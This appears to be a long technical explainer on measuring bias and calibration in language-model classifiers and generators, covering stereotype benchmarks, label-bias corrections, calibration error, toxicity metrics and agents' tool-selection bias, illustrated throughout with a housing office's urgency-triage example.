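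The same OLMo model scored 21% on religion and 57% on gender before any training, when it could not have learned a stereotype. Sentence length is a likely reason. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an untrained model gives each token a probability of about 1 in 100,000, so one extra token lowers a sentence's total log-probability by about 11.5, and the shorter sentence almost always has the higher probability. *COBIAS* (2024) criticises the original CrowS-Pairs score for not adjusting for length and for counting even a tiny difference as a preference.

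*In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý, 2023) tests whether these scores measure stereotypes at all. It swaps the gender in StereoSet's gender sentences, so that a sentence about lazy or diligent women becomes one about lazy or diligent men. RoBERTa preferred the stereotyped word in 71% of the original sentences and in 64% of the swapped ones. Of the originals that counted as stereotyped, 39% had a higher score after the swap. This is partly because stereotyped words tend to be more common in English.

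CrowS-Pairs had a similar problem. When the researchers negated the stereotype, turning "Women are weak" into "Women aren't weak", the average preference for the sentence about women hardly changed. They proposed subtracting the score for the control group from the score for the original group. If a model prefers "lazy" to "diligent" by 1.2 for women and 1.0 for men, the adjusted score is 0.2. By this measure, the English datasets still showed bias, but often in different sentences than under the original scores.

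It is also unclear why 50% should be the target. Pikuliak and colleagues point out that most people would call someone biased if they preferred the stereotype half the time. If the alternative were a neutral sentence such as "All women are people", the ideal score might be 0%.

Typed decision models can reach 50% because of sentence order rather than content. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) showed models both sentences of each CrowS-Pairs pair and asked whether sentence 1 was more stereotypical than sentence 2. Qwen3.5-9B answered yes to almost everything. It identified the stereotyped sentence with a probability of 1.000 when that sentence came first and 0.005 when it came second, which averages to about 50%.

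gpt-oss-20B had the strongest result, averaging 0.816, and the order hardly affected it. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this stereotype endorsement, but their question tests whether the model can recognise a stereotype, and a person who rejected every stereotype in the set could answer it perfectly. The original CrowS-Pairs test instead measures which sentence a model assigns a higher probability.

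Their results on BBQ are easier to interpret. On the questions without enough information for an answer, Jev correctly chose "unknown" 99.5% of the time, which left almost no biased answers to count. But when the researchers calculated the bias score from probabilities instead of choices, it was higher in all 11 categories. Asked who speaks proper English, a judge or a line cook, Jev assigned a probability of 0.64 to "unknown", 0.36 to the judge and 0.00 to the cook. The effect was small, at most 4.7 on a scale that runs to 100, and it would not affect a system that uses only the top choice, though it might affect one that acts on low probabilities.

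The housing office can use log-probability differences without any stereotyped sentences. For each matched pair of messages, it can compare the log-odds of "urgent" for the first-language and second-language versions. If the probability falls from 0.62 to 0.55, the log-odds fall by 0.29. In the earlier example, only 14 of 400 pairs received different labels, but all 400 would contribute to the average difference in log-odds. The office could therefore detect a smaller effect with the same messages.

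### Dividing out a preference for one label

A model may lean towards "urgent" before it has read anything. Contextual calibration estimates this lean by sending the usual prompt with an empty message, or a placeholder such as "N/A", where the tenant's text would go. Suppose the empty message gets "urgent" at 0.7 and a real message about a dripping tap gets 0.6. The office divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty message:

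urgent: 0.6/0.7 = 0.857

not urgent: 0.4/0.3 = 1.333

Rescaling the two scores to sum to one gives "urgent" a probability of 0.857/2.190, or 0.39, so the label changes to "not urgent". This happens because "urgent" was less likely with the real message than with no message.

With two labels, this correction is the same as raising the threshold on the original probability from 50% to 70%. It doesn't determine what the office should do, because the corrected probability of 39% is still well above the 9% threshold that the office's costs imply.

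The method assumes that an input with no content should make all the labels equally likely. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) found that this assumption can fail. On sentiment tasks, using "N/A" as the empty input to correct GPT-J, an open model from 2021, pushed its answers towards "positive". The placeholder also doesn't reveal any preference that comes from the subject matter. On a set of tweets, GPT-J had no preference between "hate" and "neutral" when given random English words. When given random words from the tweets themselves, it assigned "hate" a probability of 0.95, although the two classes were nearly the same size.

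Fei and colleagues' alternative, domain-context calibration, uses those random words as the reference. The office would draw words at random from its tenants' messages until it had as many as in an average message, send them to the model, and repeat 20 times. It would then divide the model's probabilities for each real message by the average probabilities for the random texts. This would remove any tendency to mark a text urgent just because it contains words like "leak" and "broken". On three Twitter tasks, GPT-J's average Macro-F1 was 50.8 without correction, 48.4 with contextual calibration and 64.2 with domain-context calibration.

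Batch calibration uses the model's average output on a batch of real messages as the reference. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, compared it with other corrections on five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. In 45 of 86 combinations of a model and a pair of label words, the model gave at least 80% of sentences the same label and was little or no more accurate than chance. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of the 45. Batch calibration restored an even balance of labels in all 45 and good accuracy in 36. In the other nine, the scores contained no usable information about the sentences after the preference for one label was removed.

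These test sets suit batch calibration because they were evenly split between the two labels, but the office's messages are not evenly split. Suppose 20% are urgent and the model is already well calibrated, so it gives "urgent" an average probability of 0.2. Dividing each label's probability by its average and rescaling the results to sum to 1 would turn a correct probability of 0.30 into 0.63. The office should use batch calibration only if it then multiplies by the true shares of the labels, as in the earlier correction for a changed mix of cases.

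Changing the label words may be simpler than correcting the probabilities. When the labels were "circle" and "square" and the prompt contained eight solved examples, all five of Guo and Yuan's models answered "circle" every time, but they all worked properly when the labels were "strong" and "weak".

### Two measures of label bias

To find out how much label bias remains after a correction, Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, use one measure based on probabilities and another based on the labels a model chooses. For *K* labels,

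BiasScore = ½ Σᵧ |*p̂*(*y*) − 1/*K*|

Here *p̂*(*y*) is the average probability of label *y*. The calculation first averages over the cases that truly belong to each class and then over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The other measure is the relative standard deviation of class-wise accuracy:

RSD = √[(1/*K*) Σᵧ (accᵧ − acc)²] / acc

In this formula, accᵧ is the accuracy on cases of class *y* and acc is the overall accuracy. RSD is zero if the model is equally accurate on every class.

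Reif and Schwartz tested ten models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon, on 279 tasks. The models all date from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. With at most two solved examples in the prompt, RSD was about 0.9 for base models and at least 0.6 for instruction-tuned ones, so the models did well on some classes and badly on others. With eight examples, RSD fell to around 0.4, and more examples helped little.

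Instruction tuning lowered RSD but often raised BiasScore. The two can move in opposite directions because BiasScore depends on how large the probabilities are, while RSD depends only on which label has the largest one. Imagine a test with equal numbers of urgent and non-urgent messages:

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "urgent" for urgent messages | 0.54 for all | 0.98 for all |
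| Probability of "urgent" for other messages | 0.51 for all | 0.05 for 80%, 0.95 for 20% |
| Accuracy on urgent messages | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on other messages | 0% | 80% |
| BiasScore | 0.025 | 0.105 |
| RSD | 1.00 | 0.11 |

Before tuning, the model leans only slightly towards "urgent", but this is enough for it to give every input that label. After tuning, it makes far fewer mistakes, but in each one it wrongly gives "urgent" a probability of 95%. A user who acts only on the top label would prefer the tuned model, but these confident errors are still a concern for anyone who relies on the probabilities.

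Reif and Schwartz also found that contextual calibration gave the Llama 2 models little or no improvement in performance and made label bias considerably worse in the instruction-tuned ones. Domain-context calibration helped when the prompt contained few examples, but mostly failed on instruction-tuned models when it contained eight or more. Fine-tuning on just 16 examples improved performance and lowered RSD, but raised BiasScore.

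### Long labels and missing synonyms

Both measures take the label probabilities as given. If a label has several tokens, its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer labels tend to score lower. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) shows that the usual remedy, taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, inflates the scores of labels whose later tokens are easy to predict from the earlier ones. For example, "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &", which raises the average for "Business & Finance".

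The housing office's own labels could have this problem. Suppose "urgent" has a probability of 0.40, "not" has 0.50, and "urgent" after "not" has 0.90. The product for "not urgent" is 0.45 and the geometric mean is √0.45, or 0.67. The second token adds little information, but it helps turn a narrow lead for "not urgent" into a large one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore divide each label's geometric mean by its geometric mean for an empty input. If the empty input gives 0.30 for "urgent" and √(0.60 × 0.90), or 0.73, for "not urgent", the corrected scores are 1.33 and 0.91, so "urgent" has the higher score.

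With five solved examples in the prompt, this correction raised average Macro-F1 on eight datasets by 6.9 to 8.8 points over the next-best method, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 8B's score on Banking77, a set of bank enquiries with 77 labels, rose from 37.8 with uncorrected probabilities to 59.5. But its score fell from 83.8 to 78.0 on a set of news articles with four labels, where the examples in the prompt already covered every label. The office can avoid the whole problem by using A and B as its labels.

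A model can also assign probability to words that are not permitted labels. Suppose the permitted labels are "urgent" and "routine", and the model gives "urgent" 0.10, "emergency" 0.05, "routine" 0.05 and "minor" 0.30 as the next word. Counting only the two labels gives "urgent" 0.10/0.15, or 67%. Counting "emergency" as "urgent" and "minor" as "routine" reduces its share to 0.15/0.50, or 30%.

Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026) automate this in *The Silent Vote* by adding the probabilities of words whose embeddings are close to a label's. On online comments with ambiguous toxicity, calibration error fell from 0.48 to 0.11 for Qwen3 1.7B and from 0.40 to 0.09 for Phi-4-mini. Both models are very small, and the method depends on embeddings that place synonyms close together and opposites further apart. The problem is also much smaller when the prompt asks for a letter, because the permitted codes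 then hold nearly all the probability, as Deußer and colleagues found.

### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Software sorts *n* answers into *M* bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are correct:

ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ/*n*) |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Suppose a model labels 60 messages with 90% confidence and gets 48 right, or 80%. It labels another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 26 right, or 65%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08.

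A model can have a low ECE without being able to tell cases apart, like the model in the earlier example that gives every message a 30% chance. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. It would be 0.21 for that model and 0 for one that always gave the correct answer a probability of 100%.

Calibration errors for two groups can cancel within a bin. Of the answers given at 80% confidence, 90% might be right for first-language tenants and 70% for second-language tenants. With equal numbers from each group, the overall calibration error in that bin is zero, but the error for each group is 0.10.

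Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, propose a version by gender that averages the errors for male and female pronouns:

Gender-ECE = ½(ECE_male + ECE_female)

They tested six open models on sentences about people in various occupations, such as a lawyer who said that a case "was won by him" or "by her". The table shows four of the models on one of the three datasets:

| Model | ECE | Male pronouns | Female pronouns | Gender-ECE |
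|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 0.076 | 0.085 | 0.066 | 0.076 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.109 | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.106 | 0.052 | 0.162 | 0.107 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 0.330 | 0.204 | 0.267 |

Gender-ECE averages the calibration errors for male and female pronouns, so it can hide the gap between them that it was designed to find. Llama and Qwen have almost the same Gender-ECE, but Qwen's error is three times as large for female pronouns as for male ones, while Llama's two errors are nearly equal. On another dataset, WinoBias, Qwen's error was larger for male pronouns. It is therefore better to look at the two group errors separately and not to assume that the gap will be the same on different text.

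The correct answers in this study were people's judgements of which sentence in each pair was more biased. A model with a low error therefore has confidence that matches human stereotypes, but it isn't necessarily fair. For the housing office, it would be more useful to calculate ECE separately for first-language and second-language tenants, with urgency as the correct answer.

### Jev on 37 datasets

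Deußer and colleagues' evaluation of Jev is the broadest calibration test of a typed decision model. They sent Jev 346,009 requests covering 37 public datasets for less than $10, and gave the same requests to two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 E4B. Jev scored higher than Qwen on 27 datasets and higher than Gemma on all 37.

Jev's calibration depended on the type of question:

| Type of question | Average probability of "yes" | Actual share of "yes" | Jev's ECE | Qwen's ECE | Gemma's ECE |
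|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One option from a list | – | – | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.208 |
| A single yes-or-no question | 46.5% | 51.8% | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| Many yes-or-no questions about one text | 20.9% | 4.1% | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.161 |

The figure of 0.028 was calculated from about 280,000 pooled answers, 63% of which came from three large datasets. The average error over the 22 datasets with this type of question was 0.061, and the highest was 0.279, for classifying emotions in tweets. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets, and its calibration was generally worst where its accuracy was lowest. Over all 33 datasets where Deußer and colleagues could calculate an ECE, Jev averaged 0.074 and Qwen 0.075, so Qwen, a general model whose label probabilities the user can read, was about as well calibrated as Jev.

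The last row of the table matters to anyone who checks a message for many things at once. Jev answers each question separately, so it can't take into account that only one or two of the 28 emotions usually apply. If the housing office asks separately about gas, water, electricity, damp and pests, it should expect too many "yes" answers at a threshold of 50%.

Adjusting the threshold often solved the problem. Choosing thresholds on 1,000 labelled examples raised Jev's F1 score for finding unfair terms in online contracts from 0.50 to 0.75. On a set of German consumer contracts, moving the threshold away from 50% didn't improve the results, because Jev's probabilities didn't separate void clauses from valid ones well enough.

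The probabilities were also useful for deciding which cases to send to a person. Jev classified 79.7% of all bank enquiries correctly, but 96.3% of the half it was most confident about. For emotions, the figures were 58.5% and 73.3%, so more than a quarter of the confident half was still misclassified.

Jev's scores on public benchmarks may be inflated. It did better on MMLU exam questions in subjects that require calculation (94.3%) than in other subjects (91.3%), although TypeSafe AI lists arithmetic among its weaknesses and both open models did worse in the calculation subjects. Deußer and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that Jev's training included MMLU questions, but they can't confirm this. If it did, the calibration results for older English benchmarks may also be inflated.

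### Probabilities that contradict each other

A calibrated model can still give inconsistent probabilities for a single case. For example, the office might ask Jev whether a message is urgent and get 8%, then ask whether it is not urgent and get 88%, which implies a 12% chance that it is urgent. With a threshold of 9%, the office would send someone to visit if it used the second question but not if it used the first.

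*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested whether a model's probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to one, using 160 texts with three possible labels each. The sum of Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" differed from one by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation between repeated requests would produce. For Qwen3.8-27B, the average difference was 0.293 using its token probabilities and 0.122 using the probabilities it wrote out. Jev also gave single statements too much probability. When asked about each of the three labels in turn, it gave probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average.

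Since exactly one label applies to each message, these checks don't require the correct labels. The office could run them on a few hundred old messages before staff have labelled any.

### When probabilities move and choices do not

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tests whether Jev, a model built for quick judgements, makes the mistakes people make when they judge quickly. The study collected 41,500 responses from the model between 30 September and 5 October. Most tasks used a classic psychology problem and a new version of it, and reversed the order of the options.

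Jev's reported confidence is not the probability of its chosen option. For *n* options, of which the most probable has probability *p*, the formula is

confidence = (*np* − 1)/(*n* − 1)

With two options, a probability of 80% gives a confidence of 60%. A user who sets a threshold has to know whether it applies to the probability or the confidence.

Jev gave the correct answer in all 4,500 responses to nine trick questions, such as the bat-and-ball price problem. It also chose not to invest in an unattractive project in all 2,000 responses, whether or not the scenario mentioned money already spent. But in the new version of that problem, mentioning the earlier spending raised the probability of investing from 0% to just over 9%. A system that acted on any probability above the housing office's threshold of 1/11 would have invested.

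Framing had a much larger effect on the probabilities. People tend to choose a certain outcome over a gamble when the problem describes gains, and the gamble when it describes the same outcomes as losses. In the original human study, the share who chose certainty fell from 72% to 22%. For Jev, it fell only from 100% to 97%, but the average probability of the risky option rose by 34 percentage points, and Jev's confidence fell from about 90% to between 16% and 25%. Software that sends cases below 80% confidence to a person would have decided the gain version itself and sent the loss version to a person. In the new version of the problem, Jev always chose certainty, and describing losses lowered the probability of the gamble by about 11 percentage points, so framing affects Jev but not in a consistent direction.

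An irrelevant number also influenced Jev. Before describing a shoplifting case, the researchers mentioned the total of two dice, then asked for a sentence of between three and nine months. The average sentence implied by Jev's probabilities was 6.34 months after a total of 2 and 6.81 months after a total of 12. The averages for totals of 3 and 9 differed by 0.3 months, compared with 2.5 months in a study of legal professionals. Jev's confidence was low throughout, at most 18% on average.

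One problem offered a choice between eliminating one risk completely and reducing total harm by more. The order of the options mattered more here than in most other tasks. Jev chose the larger reduction in 99.6% of responses when that option came second and 65.6% when it came first.

The worst result came from a problem about conjunctions. Two things can't be more likely to both be true than either one is alone, but people often think they are when the combination makes a better story. The problem describes a person and asks whether she is more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and belong to an activist group. Jev was right in all 500 responses to the classic version and wrong in all 500 to the new one, with an average confidence of about 95%.

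Imperatrice and colleagues then wrote 30 more conjunction problems and collected another 15,000 responses from Jev, 54% of which were wrong. Jev got eleven of the problems right every time and nine wrong every time. On two others, its accuracy went from 0% to 100% when the order of the options changed. The researchers say that Jev's success on the classic version shows that familiar problems can make a model look more reliable than it is, though it doesn't prove that Jev had memorised the answer.

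These errors are compatible with Deußer and colleagues' finding that Jev is well calibrated when it picks from a list. Calibration describes an average over many questions, so a model can be right on 97% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 97% and still be wrong every time on one kind of question.

The remaining 25,000 responses tested for discrimination. Jev had to recommend a dealer's opening price for a car from ten options between $28,750 and $30,895. The buyer was always a 30-year-old systems analyst at a bank who lived in a wealthy part of Chicago, and only the name changed. The researchers used 125 names typical of Black, Hispanic and white women and men, and asked about each name 100 times. They then repeated the test with the buyer's ethnicity and gender stated as well. To detect small effects, they averaged the ten prices, weighted by their probabilities, instead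 of using only the most probable price.

The averages for the six groups differed by at most $11 when the prompt gave only a name and by $20 when it also stated ethnicity and gender. Only one of four comparisons of Black or Hispanic buyers with white buyers showed a statistically significant difference. When the prompt stated ethnicity, Jev's average price was $12.30 lower for Black buyers than for white ones, about 0.04% of the price. In a 1995 study, real car dealers generally quoted higher prices to Black buyers than to white ones.

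This is good evidence that Jev treats these names almost equally in this scenario. It is weaker evidence about discrimination in general, because every response concerns the same prosperous customer and the same car. Asking about each name 100 times makes the averages more precise but doesn't show how Jev would respond to a poorer buyer or a different decision.

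## Generation-based measures

Generation-based measures assess bias in the text a model writes. *Fairness in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that they suit services that don't give users access to probabilities and embeddings. The housing office would need them if its agent also answered tenants. The agent could label messages from both groups equally well and still send curter replies to people who write in a second language.

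### Counting words

The simplest measures count words. A co-occurrence score compares how often a word *w* appears near words for one group, such as "she" and "woman", and near words for another:

score(*w*) = log [*P*(*w* | *A*) / *P*(*w* | *B*)]

To find these frequencies, *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) looks for group words within a window of text centred on each use of *w*. If "hysterical" makes up 6 of every 10,000 words near female words and 2 of every 10,000 near male words, its score is log 3, or about 1.10. A score of zero means no difference. Scores for rare words are unreliable. If the model used "hysterical" only eight times across equal amounts of text about women and men, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as six to two about 29% of the time.

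A related measure counts how often each group appears. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the user turns the counts into shares and compares them with a baseline. One possible comparison is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If 80% of the gendered words in a model's stories about plumbers are male and the baseline is an even split, the distance is ½(0.3 + 0.3), or 0.3. With a baseline of 90% male, it would be 0.1, and the model would seem to mention women too often.

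Counting also ignores what a sentence means. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence denying that the text identifies a Hindu as a drug dealer. A method that looks for group words might mark that sentence as biased.

### Scoring answers to matched prompts

Matched pairs work for written replies as well as for labels. The office could describe the same fault to its agent in two kinds of English and compare the replies. A second model usually scores each reply, for example on how toxic or how positive it is, and the user compares the average scores for the two groups. Requiring identical replies would be too strict, because two equally polite letters rarely use the same words.

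Researchers can train a scorer for a particular purpose. Yang and colleagues describe one project in which people labelled a model's continuations of phrases such as "This woman works as", and the researchers trained a classifier on those labels to detect how much regard a text shows for a group. Another project used a classifier of writing styles. For each style, it calculated the average probability for each group and the variance of those averages, then added up the variances across styles. If replies to first-language tenants have an average probability of 0.6 of being sympathetic and replies to second-language tenants have 0.4, that style adds only 0.01 to the total, which is harder to understand than a difference of 20 percentage points.

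### Toxicity over repeated answers

A model that is nearly always polite may occasionally write something abusive, so researchers often generate several answers to each prompt. Toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of *k* answers gets a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. If each answer has a probability *q* of doing so, independently of the others, then

toxicity probability = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

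Toxicity probability, the chance that at least one of *k* answers to a prompt is toxic, rises with *k* even though the model stays the same. Expected maximum toxicity, the average across prompts of the highest score among the *k* answers, can't fall as *k* grows either. The toxicity fraction, the share of all answers that are toxic, has no tendency to rise with *k*.

The number of answers can determine which model looks worse. In the table, both models have a toxicity fraction of 2%. Model A has a 2% chance of a toxic answer on each prompt. Model B has a 20% chance on a tenth of the prompts and a 0% chance on the rest.

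| Answers per prompt | Toxicity probability, model A | Toxicity probability, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 6.7% |
| 25 | 39.7% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 10.0% |

The toxicity fraction is most relevant to an office that sends one reply to each tenant. The higher figures are more relevant to someone checking whether a user could get an abusive answer by trying repeatedly.

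*Bring Your Own Prompts* compared five models on five sets of prompts and concluded that the prompts influenced toxicity far more than the model did. On a set designed to provoke toxic answers, every model's scores clustered near 0 and around 0.90, though the size of the upper cluster varied between models. A vendor's toxicity figure is therefore weak evidence of how toxic replies to tenants would be, unless the vendor's prompts resembled tenants' messages.

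### BBQ and its two kinds of context

BBQ is closer to classification, because the model answers each question by choosing one of three options. The benchmark has 58,492 questions in 11 categories, such as age, religion and disability. It pairs each question with an ambiguous context, which lacks the information needed to answer it, and with a context that supplies that information.

An ambiguous context in this style might describe a young tenant and an elderly tenant who both rang the office about its new payment app. The question is who couldn't work the app, and the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The informative version adds that the young tenant was stuck on the first screen and the elderly tenant had already paid and was ringing for a receipt. If a model still chooses the elderly tenant, its answer follows the stereotype even though the context contradicts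 it.

The bias score for informative contexts is

*s* = 2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers except "unknown") − 1

The score *s* runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that half of the answers other than "unknown" are stereotyped. For ambiguous contexts, the user calculates *s* from the ambiguous questions alone and multiplies it by the share of them the model got wrong. Suppose a model correctly answers "unknown" to 80 of 100 ambiguous questions, gives the stereotyped answer to 15 and names the other person in 5. Then *s* is 2 × 15/20 − 1 = 0.5, and the final score is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

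A much less accurate model can get the same score. If it answers "unknown" only 20 times, gives 45 stereotyped answers and names the other person 35 times, *s* is 0.125 and the final score is 0.8 × 0.125, again 0.10. This model names a person four times as often, but those answers are split more evenly between stereotyped and non-stereotyped choices. Accuracy should therefore appear next to the bias score.

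The housing office could use the same design. "Please ring me about the boiler" doesn't give enough information to judge urgency, whatever variety of English it is written in. If the agent is allowed to answer "unclear" but mostly answers "not urgent" when a message has grammatical errors, it is substituting an assumption about the writer for the missing information.

### Measuring average stereotype and its variation together

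A model may associate engineers with men in one sentence and with women in the next. In *Bias and Volatility*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this inconsistency with the Bias-Volatility Framework, which splits a model's "discrimination risk" into a part due to its average stereotype and a part due to its inconsistency.

For an occupation *x*, a gender *y* and a sentence context *c*, the stereotype is

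*s* = *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*)/*p*₀ − 1

Here *p* is the model's probability for words of that gender and *p*₀ is the probability an unbiased model would give, which is 0.5 with two genders. If the model gives male words a probability of 0.6 after "The engineer said that", the stereotype is 0.2 for male and −0.2 for female. A function *J* picks the largest positive stereotype, or zero if there is none. The framework then defines

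total risk = average over contexts of *J*(*s*)

bias risk = *J*(average of *s* over contexts)

volatility risk = total risk − bias risk

The result for a whole model is the average over occupations. The following three invented models all have the same average probability, 0.6, for male words:

| Model | Probability of male words in three contexts | Total risk | Bias risk | Volatility risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
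| A | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| B | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

A measure based only on the average gives A and B the same score, although B favors one gender much more strongly in some sentences. The framework distinguishes A from B, but it gives A and C the same volatility risk even though C's probabilities vary. With two groups, volatility risk is zero unless the model's preference switches from one group to the other, so it is not the same as variance.

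Liu and colleagues took their contexts from 10,000 Wikipedia articles and gave common phrases more weight. They tested 12 models, the newest of which was Llama 2. Average bias accounted for most of the gender risk. For T5, volatility contributed 0.001 of a total risk of 0.870. ALBERT had the largest volatility risk, at 0.076 out of 0.329. In a smaller test on words for disabilities, however, volatility accounted for 0.122 of BERT's total risk of 0.125.

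The choice of contexts changed the results considerably. Llama 2 had a gender risk of 0.71 with contexts from Wikipedia and 0.32 with contexts from textbooks. Its risk was higher than GPT-2's with Wikipedia contexts and lower with contexts from books, conversations, textbooks and web pages. These figures come from word probabilities, so the framework estimates what a model would write without generating any text.

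The chat versions of three sizes of Llama 2 had lower bias risk and higher volatility risk than the base versions. Liu and colleagues conclude that post-training reduces prejudice but leaves the model capricious. A simpler explanation is the way volatility risk is defined. Suppose a base model gives male words probabilities of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, and post-training lowers each by 0.25. The spread stays the same, but the first probability is now below 0.5, so volatility risk rises from 0 to 0.07. The same effect could explain why larger models and a model fine-tuned on toxic text had more bias risk and less volatility risk.

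More recent work by Hägele and colleagues and by Amin and colleagues also measures bias and variance together, but uses ordinary variance, which doesn't depend on where the average lies. This work measures errors against correct answers, though, so it doesn't replace a measure of stereotypes. A user who wants both bias and variance for stereotypes can report the average stereotype and the standard deviation across contexts.

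### Do biased answers come with biased reasoning?

Rajwal and colleagues tested whether reading a model's explanation of its answer is a good way to find bias. They had five small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, answer BBQ questions and write out their reasoning. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, judged whether each piece of reasoning was biased. An answer counted as biased if it was wrong.

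Biased reasoning and biased answers tended to occur together, but the correlation was below 0.6 for every model and category. For age, nationality and social class, it ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56. Rajwal and colleagues conclude that, unlike people, models don't always use biased reasoning when they give biased answers.

The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they appear. When two yes-or-no measures have different frequencies, their correlation can't reach 1. If 10% of the reasoning is biased and 30% of the answers are wrong, the highest possible correlation is 0.51, even if every piece of biased reasoning leads to a wrong answer. The correlation also falls if a small model answers wrongly because it misread the question, or if Llama 3 70B misjudges the reasoning.

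A second experiment shows more directly that the reasoning affects bias. Inserting biased reasoning into a model's prompt made its answers more biased, and inserting unbiased reasoning generally made them less biased. Unbiased reasoning from a different model reduced bias less. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced bias in some models and increased it in others.

The study also compared automatic methods for detecting biased reasoning. Using another language model as the judge worked best, with an average F1 score of 0.84. Another method scored 0.81. It gives the tested model the question twice, once with the original context and once with only the model's own reasoning, and measures how much its answer probabilities change. Both methods were scored against Llama 3 70B's judgments, so the scores measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

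As with the explanations in the Bangla study, staff can't judge an agent's labels by its reasoning alone.

### Comparing models with one another

Some questions have no agreed unbiased answer. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2025), in *Relative Bias*, avoid the problem by asking whether a model's answers differ systematically from those of other models. They send the same questions to all the models and compute an embedding of each answer. The embedding model also receives an instruction, such as to represent the text for detecting political censorship. For a question *q* and *K* models, the deviation of model *M* is its average distance from the others:

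δ(*q*, *M*) = Σₖ [1 − cos(*e*ₘ, *e*ₖ)] / (*K* − 1)

The model's score is the average of δ over all questions. As a check, a language model rates each answer for bias from 1 to 10, and the researchers calculate how far the ratings of the target model's answers are from the average for the other models.

The method revealed differences between services. On 100 questions about sensitive topics in China, DeepSeek R1 deviated strongly from the other models when accessed through DeepSeek's own service, but not when hosted by Amazon. On 100 questions about US politics, neither copy stood out. Meta's chatbot similarly deviated on questions about Meta, while the downloadable version of the model behind it, Llama 4, did not. Buyers therefore can't assume that a model behaves the same way on every service.

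A deviation isn't necessarily a fault, because the ratings-based score uses absolute differences. If the other models average 6 out of 10 for bias, a model rated 2 deviates as much as one rated 10. The other models in this study were mostly Western, and Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that a different set could give different results. Comparing models also wouldn't reveal a bias that they all share.

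The statistical test allows a model to differ from the others by a margin of up to 2.81 standard deviations of their average scores. The paper calls this an equivalence test, but its null hypothesis is that the model lies within the margin, so it can't show that an unflagged model agrees with the rest.

The office could run several vendors' models on last month's messages and have staff first review the messages where a single model disagrees with the others.

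### Agents choosing among equivalent tools

An agent's output includes its actions. If the housing office lets its agent assign repairs to any of five approved plumbers, the agent's choices can favour one of them even when every label and reply is fair.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, published in October, studied this kind of choice with online tools. They assembled ten groups of five tools that do the same job, such as forecasting the weather, and wrote 100 requests for each group. Each request ran five times with the list rotated, so that every tool appeared once in every position. If a model chooses tool *i* with frequency *P*ᵢ, its tool bias is the total variation distance from an even split among *K* tools:

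tool bias = ½ Σᵢ |*P*ᵢ − 1/*K*|

Position bias applies the same formula to the places in the list, and the combined score is the average of the two. These are the results for five of the seven models:

| Model | Tool bias | Position bias | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
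| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |

Moderate combined scores like these can reflect extreme bias. A model that always chose the same tool would have a tool bias of 0.8, a position bias of 0 and a combined score of only 0.4. A model that always chose the first tool on the list would have the same combined score, with the two biases swapped. Keeping the scores separate is more useful because shuffling the list removes the effect of position on which firm gets the work, but not a preference for a particular firm.

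The best predictor of how often models chose a tool was how closely its description matched the wording of the request, but all seven measured features together explained less than 40% of the variation. Scrambling the descriptions changed the choices much more reliably than scrambling the names. Training data can also create a preference. Further training Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens filled with information about one language-identification tool raised that tool's share of the model's choices from 0.6% to 12.8%.

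Their remedy is to have a smaller model list the suitable tools and software pick one of them at random. In a test of 1,000 requests, the model found 89% of the suitable tools, and 99.6% of the tools it listed were suitable. The housing office could similarly have its agent list the qualified plumbers, then choose among them by lottery or rota.

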